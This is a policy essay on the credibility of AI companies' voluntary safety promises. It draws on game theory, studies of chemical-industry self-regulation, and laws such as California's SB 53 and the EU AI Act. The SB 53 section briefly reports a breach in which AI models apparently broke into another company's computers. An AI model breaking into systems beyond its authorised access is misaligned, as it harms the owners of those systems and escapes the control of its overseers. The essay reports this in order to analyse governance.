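Fear of disaster changes the numbers in the other direction. A company that thinks a hasty release might kill its own staff and customers could value being the only one to break its promise at less than 8. It would then have no reason to break it while its rival held back. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model when no rule required it to is easier to explain this way than with the original numbers.

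A conditional commitment has two further weaknesses in AI. It relies on the threat of future losses, so it fails if one company expects to win so decisively that its rivals' later behaviour won't matter. The punishment is also dangerous, because when one company answers another's unsafe release with its own, the public faces two unsafe models.

### Promises that become too expensive

Even a company without rivals can break a sincere promise. Suppose a company gains 3 units by promising to stop if its model reaches a dangerous capability, because the promise attracts good researchers and reassures legislators. It estimates a one in ten chance of reaching that point before its safeguards are ready, and expects to lose 20 units if it has to stop. The expected loss is 2 units, less than the gain of 3, so the promise is worth making, and the company intends to keep it.

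Three years later the model reaches the capability. The company has already hired the researchers, so it keeps the benefit of 3 whatever it does next. Stopping now would reduce its payoff by the full 20, while breaking the promise would reduce it by perhaps 5 through lost trust, so the company breaks the promise.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where a plan is best when someone makes it but no longer best when they have to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the standard version in 1977 for governments, which may promise low inflation and later find it convenient to allow more. Anthropic's promise to pause fits the pattern, since its leaders came to think they might soon have to pause for years. OpenAI's compute pledge fits less well, because the cost was largest at the start and OpenAI could have calculated it before announcing the figure.

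If researchers and legislators foresee that the company will break its promise, they give it no credit for making one, and it never gains the payoff of 3. A company may therefore want someone else to be able to enforce its promise. It could also promise something less demanding that it would still be willing to do when the time came, such as a pause of limited length.

Outsiders have to work out which companies are careful. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal is informative only if it costs more for those who lack the quality it advertises. Publishing a list of principles costs every company about the same, so it doesn't show which ones are careful. Letting inspectors read internal records takes a careful company some staff time, but a careless one may lose its reputation. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 5, and inspection costs careful companies 2 and careless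 ones 7. Then only the careful companies will agree to it. But inspection also puts trade secrets at risk, so a careful company with valuable secrets might refuse too.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

These models predict that a code without penalties will attract companies that need a better reputation but will do little to change them. The American chemical industry offers a good test, because the government makes plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they have joined a code.

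The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

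King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required activities rather than results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but the code did not specify by how much, so a programme to save office paper could have counted. Members assessed their own progress once a year. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

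King and Lenox used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known brands.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on the researchers' scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. It was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined late or left early. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the code made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

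Even that is open to doubt. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and if the code raised expectations for every company, a comparison with non-members would miss part of its effect. However, improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have directed critics' attention to the companies outside it.

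Responsible Care does seem to have protected companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Investors and customers may have had good reason to trust the other companies more. But together with the emissions data, the result suggests that a code can calm the public without making an industry much cleaner.

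### Fewer accidents but more pollution

The same two economists later published two studies of the programme, which reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of harm. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The effect is large, since pollution across all the plants in their sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

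In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced accidents by 69.3 per cent. Companies that join may differ from those that don't, so they based this estimate on differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. When they compared members with similar non-members instead, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

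This is the best evidence here that a voluntary code can work. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A code without penalties can still help a company that already wants to prevent explosions, by spreading good advice. By the same reasoning, AI companies should need less outside pressure to protect their models from thieves than to hold back a profitable release.

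From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped the programme reform and "achieve its promise". But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

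| Study | Plants and period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Regression, with and without fixed effects | Members improved more slowly; not significant with fixed effects |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables; matching | 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants; 0.66 with matching |
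| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Members and non-members compared before and after certification | No discernible effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | The same comparison | No significant effect on accidents |

These two studies make it hard to argue that an outside check is enough by itself, though a statistically insignificant result does not prove that certification had no effect. A certifier can confirm that a company has the management system its code calls for even if the plant emits as much as before.

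### Promises made under the eye of a regulator

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had voluntarily committed to find and report their own violations. Those plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, so the findings don't simply support harsher threats.

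Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep the commitment. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. In a related paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, they found that plants that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, but the evidence was strong only among plants with clean records. Regulators nevertheless reduced their scrutiny of self-policing plants on average.

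The nuclear industry's experience supports the same view. The American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less with one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI companies are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete much harder.

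### Insiders who turned against older codes

None of these studies identifies a drafter of Responsible Care who later rejected it. The closest case is an adviser, the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who joined the programme's Public Advisory Panel in 1994. According to *Corporate Self-Regulation*, the association chose the panel's members, set its agenda and gave it no research budget. Partridge was impressed by several executives and by the plants he visited, some of which released water clean enough to feed nature reserves. But the panel met less often after 1996, and the association increasingly brought it decisions that had already been made.

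Partridge thinks the main cause was that more defensive and profit-minded executives replaced the programme's founders as they retired. In December 2000 the association told the panel's members that the panel would close. At the last meeting, in June 2001, Partridge said he had arrived open to persuasion and was leaving with "renewed conviction" that the industry needed government regulation. He argued that legal minimum standards help industry too, because they prevent a "race to the bottom". The association's president replied that he was disappointed.

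Like Axon's advisers, Partridge observed the code from outside the companies and lost his position when the association no longer wanted the advice. He also had no complaint about the text. A British example is weaker still. Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* quotes Paul Leinster, a former employee of the British chemical trade association, as doubting that self-regulation could achieve what was needed. By then he worked for a regulator, the Environment Agency, and the article does not say he helped with the drafting.

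The diamond trade offers a much clearer case. Ian Smillie was a leading designer of the Kimberley Process, an international scheme to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars. The Independent's *The return of blood diamonds* reported that he had "stomped out" six years after the scheme began, warning that governments and industry were failing to act against gross violations.

But the Kimberley Process had legal backing. One of its creators recalls in IHRB's *Rough Business* (2010) that every participating country passed binding legislation. Smillie's resignation therefore suggests that a law may not settle the matter, because drafters can be as disappointed by a rule that officials don't enforce as by a broken promise.

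### California's SB 53

Since 2025, several legislatures have attached legal consequences to documents that AI companies write for themselves. California was first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

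The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and their reasons for the change, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about certain serious incidents. The law defines catastrophic risks as those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

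According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law also bars companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

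The fine is small compared with what companies might gain by breaking a promise. If one point in the two-company game were worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum for a single violation. A lawsuit would do a company more damage than the fine, since it could frighten customers and investors and bring internal documents into court. The law probably works more by exposing companies than by making violations unprofitable.

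SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. If an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities endanger the public or that it has broken the law, the company may not forbid or punish a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this protection also covers anonymous reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, which resembles one of the demands in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

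*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection under the state's law. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might, but the law does not list outside evaluators among the people employees may safely report to. Employees who qualify can sue, but *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025) explains that they can obtain only court orders and legal fees. Other state laws may offer them further remedies.

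### The first tests of the California law

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul commitments, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The accusation that OpenAI broke the law therefore depends on how a voluntary text is interpreted.

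The second accusation concerned the Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had committed to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and that the Midas Project could not find them. It is easier to prove that a document is missing than that a company breached an ambiguous clause. Neither accusation is a legal finding, and the Midas Project cannot sue under the law.

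The Hugging Face breach revealed a different gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the breach, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law probably did not apply because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. That definition excludes a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone, although such a break-in may be the best warning the state could get.

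OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). The request fits the model of time inconsistency, in which a company benefits from rules that keep it to its promises. But OpenAI may simply have wanted to look responsible after its models hacked somebody, and stricter rules would also bind its rivals.

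### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's approach. In June 2025, the legislature passed a tougher version that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53 by removing that ban and lowering the maximum fine to $3 million. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

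The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets duties that apply whatever a company has promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company that refuses to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, as Meta did, must show another way that it meets these duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
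|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the company | Its own published framework; reports on models and incidents | Its own published framework; reports on incidents | Legal duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risk |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
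| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of €1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only four months ago, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It is therefore too early to judge whether these powers change what companies do.

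Illinois has also passed a law of this kind. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply the California and New York model nationally and permanently override the state laws. Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied it in detail, worries that it leaves enforcement to a single official in the Department of Commerce, and no state could step in if that official did nothing.

### Do these laws reward weak promises?

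A law that makes safety promises enforceable could lead companies to make weaker ones. Under SB 53, a company that promises ten safety measures and fails to carry out one has broken the law, but a violation is harder to prove against a rival whose framework contains only vague intentions. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic already deal with SB 53 in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. This lets them meet their legal duties in one document and put their more ambitious plans in another, which they can change with less legal risk. They may only want to avoid confusing regulators, but the arrangement would also suit a company that wanted to limit its liability.

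SB 53 partly protects against this. It lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a company cannot leave out security or the testing of dangerous capabilities altogether. A company that weakens its framework has to publish its reasons. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk can also apply to claims a company makes in voluntary documents. But the law does not set a level of risk that a company must stay below.

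Supporters accept that weakness because they doubt that legislators can choose the right level yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the California approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks what they say about those practices. The findings can then inform stricter laws.

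This is a reasonable defence of a first law, provided that legislators pass a second one. The Carnegie report itself says California needs better ways to test models and more complete reports of serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves give people valuable experience, but they leave few experts who are independent of both the companies and the state.

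The European approach addresses the objection more directly, because a company cannot reduce its duties by writing a weak framework. But it leaves officials with the problem of deciding how much risk reduction is enough.

### Independent audits

Somebody has to check that a company has followed the rules that bind it, whether they are in a statute or the company's own framework. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work on this problem. The institute develops standards for auditors but does not audit companies itself. It argues that companies should not be allowed to grade their own work.

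Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level have limited access and time, much like outside testers today. The evidence at the highest level would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. Brundage hopes that customers, investors and insurers will demand audits even where no law requires them. Sam Altman has said that independent auditing at the federal level "makes a lot of sense", according to a reporter's notes that Mowshowitz quotes.

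The chemical industry's experience suggests what such audits would need. King and Lenox called for "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to punish or expose it. Responsible Care used outside certifiers, but the studies found no measurable gain from their work. An AI auditor who only confirmed that a company had a safety committee and a testing procedure might do no better. The auditor would have to examine whether the tests could detect a dangerous model and whether managers acted on the results. An auditor whose fee depends on the company's goodwill also has a reason to be lenient.

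In the two-company game, a good audit raises the chance of catching a breach. That does little to deter breaches if the only penalty is a $1 million fine. It could deter them much more if companies had made conditional commitments to one another, because each would know that an auditor's report could lead its rivals to stop keeping theirs.
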